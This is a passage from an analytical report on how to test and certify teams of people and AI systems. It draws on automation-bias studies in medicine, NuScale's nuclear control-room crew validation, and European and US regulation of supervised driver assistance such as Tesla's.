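| Diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 | 92% | 74% | 76% |
| Maths, physics and morals, GPT-4o | 71% | 55.5% | about 80% |
| The same, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 55.5% | about 72% |
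| Questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident | 37.7% | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The third column can't be calculated from the first two. GPT-4, the strongest AI in the table, raised its users' score by two points, while one of the weakest raised its users' by 16.

### How often the team is right

A short formula shows what the component scores leave out. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the chance that the person ends up right when the AI is right, and r the chance that the person ends up right when the AI is wrong. Then

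team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r.

Someone who accepts everything the AI suggests has a = 1 and r = 0, and the team is exactly as accurate as the AI. Now suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, but people end up right in only 70% of those cases, because they misread or distrust it, and in 30% of the cases where it is wrong. The team scores

0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68.

A person who scores 80% alone would do better without this AI. Component tests would measure the AI's 95% and the person's 80%, but neither test would measure a or r.

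The formula also helps explain why people so rarely improve on a strong AI. The team beats the AI alone only if the person rescues more wrong answers than they spoil right ones:

(1 − p) × r > p × (1 − a).

An AI that is 95% accurate gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. For the team to be more accurate than the AI alone, the person must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. Someone who corrects 30% of the wrong answers can change only about 1.6% of the right ones before the team does worse than the AI. This limit falls as the AI becomes more accurate. It would be about 11% for the same person working with the AI that classified birds and hotel reviews with 73% accuracy.

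The person may still be useful. The formula counts all errors equally, but a supervisor who introduces ten harmless errors while preventing one fatal one may be well worth having. A certifier would then need to score serious errors separately. The law may also require a person to make the decision, in which case the team should be compared with people working alone.

All three numbers have to be measured under the conditions in which the team will work. In Bean's study, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but a relevant condition came up in only about 70% of their conversations with users. Putting 95% into the formula would have overstated the team's score even before accounting for users' decisions.

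The rates a and r also change when the AI changes. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and its users end up right in 95% of the cases where it is right (a) and 50% of the cases where it is wrong (r). The team is then right 90.5% of the time. An update halves the AI's errors, so it is now right 95% of the time. But users who rarely see a mistake stop looking for them, and r falls to 10% while a stays the same. The team is now right 90.75% of the time. The AI has improved by 5 percentage points and the team by only 0.25, which a developer who tested only the AI would not know.

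### What people do when the AI is wrong

Researchers can measure r directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

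Training in AI does not remove the problem. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The researchers had put serious errors into the model's suggestions for half of the physicians, chosen at random, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. NEJM Clinician summarises the trial in *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

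*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians diagnosing autism in children were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. If those rates held, the team would be right only 62.5% of the time even with a perfect AI, and raising the AI's accuracy from 80% to 100% would add just 4.5 percentage points to the team's. The developers would gain more by finding out why clinicians reject correct suggestions. The clinicians felt more confident with the AI switched on, but their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right.

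Most ways of helping people use AI improve their accuracy more when the AI is right than when it is wrong. When Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it had answered wrongly. The smaller rise could be due to chance. A product team that looked only at the average would conclude that its users had become better at checking the AI.

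### The same abilities in different roles

The person has mostly been taking advice in the experiments so far, but changing the person's role can change the result even if everyone's abilities stay the same. In Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, a simulated ground vehicle has to cross a network of roads, some of them mined. A drone films the roads ahead, and either an AI or a human expert judges whether each one is clear. The AI takes one minute per road and the expert takes 30, but the AI's accuracy varies more with the terrain (wooded, sandy, rocky or grassy). Hitting a mine adds a 40-minute delay.

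With the AI alone, the vehicle crossed in 75.6 minutes on average and hit 0.26 mines per trip. With the expert alone, it hit none but took 212 minutes. When a person reviewed the AI's judgements and sent the doubtful ones to the expert, the vehicle crossed in 101.8 minutes without hitting a mine.

*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) added more roles. In one, the AI can overrule the person if it is sufficiently more confident. In another, the person can veto a route but doesn't have to respond, and in a third, the person only tells the AI to be cautious or aggressive. With the same human and AI abilities, speed and the number of mines hit differed significantly between these roles, and the team's results did not always fall between those of the AI alone and the person alone.

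Enlarging the map also greatly changed the relative performance of some arrangements, even though the density of mines and the confidence of the AI and the person stayed the same. The best role on one map may therefore not be the best on another, which is a reason to name both the role and the environment in a certificate's operating limits.

The simulated people follow rules, however. The one who approves the AI's judgements demands a little less confidence after each correct one and 20% more after the vehicle hits a mine. The 20% is an assumption built into the simulation, so the results cannot show that real people react this way. The simulation also cannot show whether an approver would stop reading the screen after two quiet hours or misunderstand the AI's confidence score. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, presents such simulations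 as a way to decide which arrangements are worth testing with people. That is a sensible use, but the failure of Bean's simulated patients is a reason not to rely on simulations for more.

In one arrangement, the person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer, so neither advises the other, and a statistical rule combines the two answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which such combinations beat both medical professionals and AI systems, because the two made different kinds of error. Combining answers works only where their errors differ in this way, and Xu's results suggest that on some tasks there is little to gain.

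### What a certifier would have to test

The minimum experiment has three arms: AI alone, people alone, and the two together. It shows whether the team performs worse than one of its parts, but not why, and it may include too few AI errors to show how people handle them. A fourth arm with planted AI errors provides enough cases to study this.

| Arm | Conditions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
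| AI alone | The inputs it will get in practice | p |
| People alone | The tools they would otherwise use | The baseline to beat |
| Together | The AI's real outputs | The team's accuracy and speed |
| Together, with planted errors | Some outputs deliberately wrong | a and r |

Planting errors is mainly a matter of numbers. Suppose r is around 30% and a certifier wants to know it to within ten points either way. That takes about 80 wrong outputs. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the certifier would need about 1,600 ordinary cases to collect them, but only 400 if a fifth of the outputs are wrong. The real number would be higher, because several answers from one person are worth less than the same number from different people. (Nuclear regulators, who may have only a few crews to test, face a harder version of this problem.)

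The certifier can then put the measured a and r into the formula with the AI's true accuracy. But people who meet an error in every fifth case will probably become more suspicious than they would be at work, and r will look too good. The problem is worse at higher error rates. In a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half of the AI recommendations contain deliberate errors, according to the study listing on Syfrah. That suits the trial's purpose, which is to compare two interfaces, but it would give a poor estimate of how often doctors catch rare mistakes. Starting with a long run of correct outputs, as Dratsch and colleagues did on a small scale, should help. Comparing the formula's prediction with the team's score in the arm with real outputs should help too. If the prediction is much higher, the planted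 errors have distorted people's behaviour.

The planted errors should also resemble the AI's own. An AI tends to fail on particular kinds of case, which may be hard for people too, and an error invented for an easy case will be easier to catch. The best source is the AI's record of past failures. Errors should be planted only in simulations, never in the care of real patients. Trials in real services can supply the arms without planted errors, as one did for breast screening in Sweden.

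Testers can measure reliance in more detail by asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's. *Over-reliance* is the share of cases in which someone who was right switches to the AI's wrong answer, and *under-reliance* is the share in which someone who was wrong keeps their answer although the AI is right. The two problems call for opposite remedies, and testers cannot tell them apart from the team's accuracy alone. Answering first may make people rely less on the AI, so testers should use this method with only some participants unless people also answer first in the real job.

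Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI is only moderately related to skill at working alone, and that at least 38% of the variation in it cannot be predicted from solo performance. A professional licence earned without the AI is therefore weak evidence that its holder can use it well. If the certificate covers all licensed nurses, the experiment's sample has to include nurses who are bad at working with AI, and the test report should give the spread of scores as well as the average.

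Asking users whether the AI helps can't replace these experiments. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the experiment still shows how wrong people can be about their own performance. Good design doesn't replace testing either. Mike Rayo's laboratory at Ohio State University has tested people and machines together since 2020. In Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, he says that a technology that follows all of his group's design principles "probably still isn't quite ready" without an empirical evaluation.

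Medical researchers have begun to build tests of this kind. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) gave physicians a voice-based assistant to use in difficult simulated consultations. Before anyone used the assistant with patients, they set out to measure its benefit and the physicians' over-reliance on it.

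## Nuclear control rooms and the testing of whole crews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects companies that design a new control room to test it with whole crews. In an *integrated system validation*, trained operators run a simulated plant through normal operation, faults and emergencies, and the testers judge the hardware, software and people as one system.

O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues developed the method for the NRC in *Integrated System Validation* (1997). They argued that a complex system's performance emerges from how its components work together, so the traditional approach of showing that the components are reliable is inadequate to validate it. NRC reviewers apply the method through NUREG-0711, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), a guide that covers a control room from early planning to monitoring in service.

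### Twelve reactors and six operators

NuScale Power, a company in Oregon, wanted to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room with six licensed operators. NRC rules did not provide for more than two reactors per control room. In the NuScale presentation *Operating Crew Performance with Advanced Technologies*, Tovar and Bowman (2020) calculate that the existing rules would have required six control rooms and 30 operators on each shift. Nobody had run such a plant, so NuScale had to support its proposal with simulator tests.

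The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes an August 2016 staffing test in which two crews each worked through three scenarios over two weeks. NRC staff watched for one of the weeks. According to the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its safety evaluation of the design, the scenarios combined faults and emergencies on several reactors at once. The testers checked whether the operators completed their tasks, whether their workload was manageable and how good their *situation awareness* was, meaning how well they understood what the plant was doing and would do next. In one event, a single reactor's power rose unexpectedly, and the operators noticed within seconds of the change appearing on the display. They completed every task, and the NRC concluded that the results supported the staffing plan.

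Two crews each ran three scenarios, for only six runs in total, all under high workload. The runs tested the number of operators more than the control room itself.

### Building the full test

The full validation followed in 2018, with three crews and 12 scenarios. NUREG-0711 has criteria for each step of such a test.

The designers begin by sampling operating conditions. They have to cover a range of plant states, operator tasks and circumstances known to provoke errors, and combine these into scenarios. They should not choose too many scenarios that are easy, familiar or likely to end well. NuScale emphasized failures of displays and automation because its control room depended more on digital technology than existing control rooms did.

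The simulator has to match the planned control room's layout, displays, procedures, lighting and noise, and the delay before a reading changes. No NuScale plant existed for comparison, so the company checked its simulator against engineering analyses and expert judgement. The simulator had two structural columns that the real room would not have and that could block an operator's view. The NRC accepted them because they made the crews' work harder.

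NRC auditors were less satisfied with the list of plant systems that NuScale had left out of the simulator. According to Chowdhury's (2019) *Audit Summary Report for the Regulatory Audit of NuScale Power, LLC*, NuScale had omitted many of these systems because operators had no controls for them in the control room. The auditors objected that such systems can still affect the plant dramatically. NuScale then gave a reason for each omission and described how it might affect the test.

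The crews should resemble the people who will run the plant. NUREG-0711 rules out members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier tests and crews picked for being good. NuScale used 22 people. Nine had held operating licences at commercial plants, eight had worked at commercial or Navy reactors without such a licence, and five were engineering graduates with no operating experience. One of the 22 had taken part in the 2016 test, which the NRC thought unlikely to bias the results much. All 22 had nine weeks of classroom training and ten weeks in the simulator, but did not practise the test scenarios. A separate crew did a trial run to check the procedure.

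Some measures decide whether the design passes, and others help explain why a crew did well or badly. Testers record what happens to the plant and whether the crew completes its main tasks. They also record secondary tasks, such as finding the right display, and whether people can comfortably reach and read everything. Questionnaires measure workload and situation awareness. NuScale originally planned to give these only at the end of each scenario. Murray (2017), in *Audit Report Summary for the Regulatory Audit of NuScale Power, LLC*, reports that NRC staff objected that operators' answers might mostly reflect the last few minutes, and that the questions could not show whether operators had been able to anticipate what would happen next. NuScale later revised its measures, and the NRC accepted them.

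NuScale set the pass criteria in advance, based on equipment limits, operating rules and the assumptions in its risk analysis. For tasks that help prevent core damage or a large release of radiation, crews had to finish within 75% of the available time. The remaining quarter allowed for slower crews than those in the test. For short tasks this margin is small, only 15 seconds if the limit is one minute. The auditors raised this point, and NuScale showed them that very few tasks had such short limits.

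Finally, the testers record every problem as a *human engineering discrepancy*. In NuScale's scheme, Priority 1 problems could affect safety, and they include every failure to meet a pass criterion. NuScale had to resolve these before it could call the validation complete. Priority 2 problems could affect how the plant performs, and the company promised to fix them before handing over a plant. It could leave Priority 3 problems to the plant's owner. After a fix, the testers normally repeat the kind of test that found the problem.

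### Four kinds of validity

A crew's success in a simulator is useful only if it predicts success in the plant. O'Hara and colleagues name four kinds of validity that this prediction depends on.

*System representation* is how well the test reproduces the important features of the real plant, its people and its events. NuScale's main difficulty here was having no real plant to copy. *Performance representation* is how completely the measures capture good and bad performance. A questionnaire that didn't measure the operators' ability to anticipate events would have made the measures less complete.

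*Test design* concerns bias from the way the testers run the test. NUREG-0711 says nobody who worked on the design should be on the test team, but NuScale included some of its designers. It argued that they knew what the design was meant to achieve and could see where it fell short. The NRC accepted this because the main pass criteria were objective and two independent observers had an equal say in classifying problems. But if an independent observer disagreed with the others, NuScale's senior management would decide. The NRC could inspect the original notes but did not run the test itself.

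*Statistical conclusion* validity is how well the results from a few crews support a claim about all the crews that will run the plant. This was the weakest part of NuScale's case.

### What the crews did

Testing took seven weeks, and NRC staff watched for two of them. The crews generally did well. NuScale's risk analysis had identified two operator actions as especially important, and the crews never used more than 28% of the time available for them. Their workload was low, their situation awareness was high, and they noticed when the testers made the automation fail. Chowdhury reports that in a scenario where the crew had to evacuate the control room, an operator needed three seconds to shut down one reactor and start its safety systems.

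Operators made several errors, but none affected safety or involved operating the wrong equipment. The NRC cautioned that such a small test was unlikely to reveal *errors of commission*, in which an operator takes a harmful action rather than omitting a necessary one. With 12 reactors on one console, for example, an operator could act on the wrong reactor.

The one clear failure came in a scenario that required the crew to declare an *emergency action level*, a standard category that determines the emergency response, within 15 minutes. Both crews that ran the scenario failed to do so.

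Under NuScale's plan this was a Priority 1 problem, but the company reclassified it as Priority 2, arguing that features of the test had contributed to the failures and that the plant had remained safe. Chowdhury reports that NRC staff initially disagreed because they worried that operators might not be able to carry out the emergency plan in a more serious event. The staff then checked the displays and the wall chart that operators use to choose the level, and found that these gave enough information. They concluded that better training would be enough and that the classification mattered little, because NuScale had promised to fix problems of both priorities.

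Nobody tested the remedy because, according to the NRC, the two crews now knew how important the declaration was and would probably have passed whether or not the training worked. New crews would not have had that problem, but training them would have taken about five months. NuScale passed the recommendation on to whoever would eventually train a plant's operators. The NRC also pointed out that crews had made the declaration in other scenarios and that existing plants deal with such failures through training. This is reasonable evidence that training can work, but it does not show that training solved this problem.

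In August 2020 the NRC approved the design, judging that the tests supported the conclusion that operators could run the plant safely. Its rule certifying the design included the requirement for six operators.

### What three crews can prove

A year before the test, NRC staff had questioned the number of crews. NuScale planned for at least two of its three crews to run each scenario, and Murray notes that other companies had used or proposed more. The staff asked NuScale to justify concluding from so few runs that the system would perform acceptably.

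Suppose, hypothetically, that all three crews had run all 12 scenarios without a failure. That makes 36 successful runs. If the runs were independent and each had the same probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁶. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)³⁶ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 0.08.

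Even a perfect result would therefore leave open a failure rate of about 8%, or one run in 12.

Runs by the same crew are not independent, however. A crew with a good supervisor may pass everything, and a crew that communicates badly may struggle throughout. In the extreme case, a crew that passes one scenario would pass them all, and the other 11 runs would reveal nothing more about how crews differ. The sample size would then be three:

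(1 − p)³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

Three crews with no failures would be consistent with a population in which 63% of crews fail. The 36 runs are worth somewhere between three and 36 independent ones. If the correlation between runs by the same crew were 0.3, a standard approximation would make them worth about eight, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 30%.

Adding scenarios makes the test cover more situations but does little to show how much crews vary. NuScale would have needed 29 crews, all successful, to get the limit down to 10% without assuming that runs are independent, and 59 to get it down to 5%. These calculations also treat the crews as a random sample of future operators, although NuScale trained them all in the same programme.

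A small test can still reveal a common problem. If only one crew in ten missed the deadline for declaring an emergency, two crews would both miss it in only about one test in a hundred. Both crews here missed it but met all the other pass criteria, so this was unlikely to be chance. Something about the scenario, the training or the control room probably made the declaration difficult for most crews.

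NuScale answered the NRC's question by arguing that the plant's safety depends little on its operators. O'Hara and colleagues had written that the less a system's performance depends on what people do, the fewer crews a test needs. In the accidents that the plant must be designed to withstand, automatic systems make the reactors safe and keep them safe for at least 72 hours without operator action. The risk analysis found only six control-room actions that could help in even less likely accidents, and NuScale arranged the scenarios so that all three crews performed each action at least once. An operator must turn a separate switch for a reactor before operating its safety equipment from the normal workstations, and the automatic protection overrides the operator if conditions become unsafe. The NRC noted uncertainties in the risk analysis but accepted the argument.

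Suppose a demanding event happens once in 100 years and causes an accident only if both the crew and the automatic protection fail. Suppose also that the protection fails once in 10,000 times, independently of the crew.

| Crew failure rate | With automatic protection | With the crew as the only protection |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | One accident in 12.5 million years | One in 1,250 years |
| 63% | One in about 1.6 million years | One in about 160 years |

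Even the worst rate that a test of three crews cannot rule out may be tolerable with the automatic protection, but neither rate would be tolerable without it. A certifier should therefore ask how much depends on the person before deciding how many teams to test. A small test was defensible for NuScale because the operators had little to do in an accident, but the same number of crews would be far too few for a team in which the person is the last line of defence.

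The NRC offers "no specific guidance" on how many crews to use, as John O'Hara, lead author of both documents behind the method, told a workshop in 2015. His paper in the international Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) adds that testing more crews costs more and that a single plant may have few to spare.

### Licences, procedures and monitoring

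The NRC supplements the crew test with rules on licensing and training. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever a reactor is running, and plants must have systematic training programmes. Validation with three crews can show that a control room is usable by people with typical training, while individual licensing is meant to keep out people who fall well short of that standard. But licensing tests only one component of the team, the individual operator, so it does not show how well a particular group works together.

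Procedures reduce how much crews have to improvise. NuScale's two important actions took only a few steps, and alarms signalled when operators should start. The plant's owner writes the final procedures and training programme, and the NRC reviews both before granting the owner a licence.

The scenarios were also harder than ordinary work, on the reasoning that a crew that can handle several emergencies at once can handle one. That reasoning is less convincing for a quiet night shift, when people may stop paying attention. The NRC considered this problem when NuScale proposed cutting the crew from six operators to three. In a second NRC evaluation, also titled *Human Factors Engineering*, for a later design with six reactors, the staff acknowledged that operators with too little to do may be slow to notice changes.

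NuScale had tested the smaller crew on the 12-reactor simulator under high workload. The NRC accepted those results for the later six-reactor design, since fewer reactors mean less work. For low workload, it relied on argument instead of test results: one operator's main duty is to watch the plant, alarms signal changes, and no action is urgent. These reasons are good for this plant but would be weaker for a person who supervises an AI system and may have to step in within seconds. The high-workload test could not supply the missing evidence about low workload. The six-reactor design still needs its own full validation before a plant can operate.

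Before start-up, an inspection must confirm that the control room as built matches the one the crews tested. The last element of NUREG-0711, *human performance monitoring*, continues for the life of the plant. It is meant to show that changes to the plant have not made it significantly less safe and that the conclusions from the original tests still hold. When the NRC approved the 12-reactor design, it had detailed evidence about the crews in 2018, but for later crews it had only a requirement that a future owner describe a monitoring programme.

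### Carrying the method over to AI

Much of this would work for a control room with an AI adviser. The testers would run one fixed version of the AI in the simulator, and the inspection before start-up would confirm that the plant had the same version. The first update would cause difficulty because the AI would no longer be the version that was tested.

NuScale hired its test operators in December 2017 and submitted the results in March 2019, according to Tovar and Bowman. An AI developer could release several new versions in 15 months. Nobody could repeat the whole process for each version, so a certifier would need a smaller test for updates.

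NuScale's retests show how this works with conventional software. After changing one display, the company repeated a scenario with two operators instead of five, because the other three would not have used that display. It ended the scenario once the two had used it. Chowdhury reports that NRC staff found this acceptable. Such a narrow retest depends on knowing exactly what has changed and which operators will notice. Developers may not know this after retraining an AI model, so each retest would need a broad sample of scenarios. The plant could keep a standard set, but would have to replace scenarios as crews came to know them.

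Testers would also have to plant wrong advice from the AI adviser in the scenarios, because it may not trigger an alarm. NuScale's automation, by contrast, stops, pauses or alerts the operator when the process reaches set limits, and its failures trigger alarms. The testers would need crews working without the AI for comparison as well, since integrated system validation normally tests only the finished combination against fixed criteria.

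In the NEA proceedings of the 2015 workshop, O'Hara suggested that as plants become more automated, validation should measure operators' trust in the automation. He also noted that people's preferences are a poor guide to how well they perform.

The core review criteria are older than today's AI models. In April 2025, the NRC's web page for its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* still listed the 2012 revision as the newest. A company could use that revision to test a crew with a fixed AI model, but would have to add its own tests for wrong advice and justify how much to retest after each update.

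## Approval of driver assistance that needs an attentive driver

In partial, or level 2, automation, a car steers and brakes by itself, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over when the car gets something wrong. The driver stays responsible for everything the car does. NuScale trained its test operators for 19 weeks, but people who buy these cars may have no preparation beyond an ordinary driving licence.

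It is fairly easy to test whether a car with driver assistance detects that its driver has looked away. It is much harder to test whether a driver who is watching the road will take over in time, and existing rules and ratings mostly don't test this.

### What the car must do about an inattentive driver

The main international rules are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), or R171, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). They took effect in September 2024 and work through *type approval*, in which a national authority approves a model before the maker can sell it. Other countries can then recognise the approval.

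UNECE warns that the better a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less closely they will supervise it. R171 therefore requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away while the car is travelling at more than 10 km/h, the car has to respond in stages. The table gives the latest time allowed for each stage, and how far the car has travelled by then at 100 km/h.

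| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Warn the driver to look at the road | 139 m |
| 8 seconds | Warn more strongly, with sound or vibration | 222 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 361 m |
| 18 seconds | Start an emergency procedure to stop safely | 500 m |

A driver who lets go of the wheel but keeps looking ahead gets up to ten seconds before the first warning. Some cars must be able to move to a slower or emergency lane before stopping on a motorway, if that is possible and safe. If a driver's inattention sets off more than one emergency stop, the assistance must stay blocked until the car is restarted.

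Looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road. A glance back at the road can count after as little as a fifth of a second, so manufacturers also need a way to handle drivers who keep glancing up from a phone.

UNECE acknowledges that monitoring is "not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement", so a driver who stares ahead while thinking about something else can pass every check. R171 requires manufacturers to design the car so that the driver can safely correct anything the car does, allowing for reaction time, but it doesn't specify a reaction time.

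### How the authority tests it

The maker declares the speeds up to which the car can avoid certain collisions, for example with a stationary car or a crossing pedestrian. It also has to supply evidence that the car succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The authority runs or watches each basic test twice, with a third run if one fails, and the car needs two successes. A car that really succeeded only 70% of the time would pass with a probability of

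0.7² + 2 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78.

The authority therefore depends heavily on the maker's own evidence. But it then varies the conditions, for example by using a smaller pedestrian or a car parked at an angle, and assesses the maker's car in traffic on a route the authority chooses.

In the track tests, the driver must not correct the steering, so these are component tests of the car. The authority also has to check that the monitoring and warnings work. It has to test some situations at the system's limits, such as a hard-to-detect object, to see whether a driver can keep the car under control.

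These last checks are the closest R171 comes to a team test, but it doesn't specify how many drivers to use, how to choose them or how quickly they must react. A professional test driver who knows where the object is could pass easily. Makers must submit evidence that their monitoring and warnings are effective. That evidence could include a good study of ordinary drivers, but R171 doesn't require one.

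### Reports from the road

After approval, the maker must notify the authority of any crash it learns of that set off an airbag or left someone needing medical help. This applies if the assistance was on at the time or within the previous five seconds, so it includes crashes where the system switched off just before impact. The maker must then investigate whether the assistance contributed to the crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025), a page in a database of vehicle rules, describes a supplement that adds guidance on how authorities can share information about such incidents.

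The maker must also report at least once a year on the distance driven with assistance, the number of serious crashes, the emergency procedures for unresponsive drivers and the times the system switched itself off. The report does not have to include how often drivers had to correct the system's mistakes.

Under R171, the maker has to notify the authority of changes to an approved system, and the authority decides whether to test it again. R171 does not require a similar review when drivers become more complacent while the software stays the same.

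### Amendments that give the car more to do

The original text left blanks for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, and UNECE has been filling them in. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of the latest series of amendments. These amendments let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere.

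The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, opposes the change. It argues that people pay less attention as systems improve, and that a driver who is watching the road may still not be ready to act.

Some governments also raised doubts at a January 2026 meeting, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of R171 were safe enough. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. This explains why the amendments were so frequent, but it is not evidence that the earlier versions were safe. Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but worried that assistance was getting too close to full automation. In May the working party sent further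 supplements forward for a vote in November.

### BMW and Tesla in Europe

Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW was the first maker to gain German approval for a hands-off system under R171. The most disputed approval is for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which, despite its name, needs a driver's constant attention. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026, partly under R171 and partly through exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. Article 39 allows new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the maker shows that it is at least as safe.

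Electrek (2026) reports that the testing included 1.6 million km on EU roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers and more than 4,500 track scenarios. These totals don't measure how quickly drivers took over. RDW says it examined the system for over 18 months and that using it correctly makes roads safer. As with Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the hard part is knowing how often people will use the system correctly. ETSC has asked RDW how reliably the car detects that a driver is holding something, and whether R171's reporting duties apply to this approval.

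*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla, the applicant, pressed RDW to scale back the review and objected to a bill of €365,000.

According to EVwire, RDW later reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands without a relevant incident. Even if RDW would have learned of every such incident, the true rate could still be as high as one per 8 million km, at 95% confidence. Fatal crashes are much rarer than that even without assistance, so the Dutch figures cannot yet show whether the system prevents or causes them.

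In November 2026, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that the system may now exceed the speed limit by at most 10%. In a 50 km/h zone, that lowers the maximum from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. The lower speed gives the driver more time to take over. At 75 km/h, a driver has a third less time to react to an obstacle at a given distance than at 50 km/h. The system also has a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

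By mid-November, 11 European countries permitted Tesla FSD, according to *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries* (Herger, 2026). *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reported that Italy's endorsement then brought the total to 12 of the EU's 27 members, three short of the number needed for EU-wide approval. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

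### The Autopilot investigation

In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and no authority has to approve driver assistance before it goes on sale. Once it is on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and can order recalls. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which has many criticisms of assisted driving, considers Europe worse off for having no central agency that investigates such crashes.

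NHTSA began investigating Tesla's older Autopilot system in August 2021, after Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adapts to traffic. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. The investigators set aside 377 because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged.

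In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. The investigators studied 143 of these crashes in detail, and for 109 of those they could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
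| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In a separate count of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. This is evidence that a driver can satisfy a monitoring system and still fail to take over.

R171's monitoring might not fail as badly as Tesla's, which NHTSA considered weak compared with other makers'. A stricter check of where drivers were looking might have caught some of them. But in 50 of the 109 crashes the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, so a driver who looked away just as it appeared could have crashed before R171 required any warning.

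The crash data also cannot show how often drivers fail, because NHTSA did not count the times they succeeded. The 211 crashes would mean a failure rate of about 2% if drivers had prevented a crash in 10,000 similar situations, but about 17% if they had prevented one in only 1,000.

In another 111 crashes, drivers appeared to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. Autopilot resisted small steering corrections and turned off its steering if the driver turned the wheel harder, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

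### The recall and whether it worked

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, accepting that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that, according to Teslarati, added checks when a driver turned on automatic steering or used it off the motorway, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. It found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

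On the same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and mentions concerns from early tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and the driver could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released other updates on related problems without including them in the recall.

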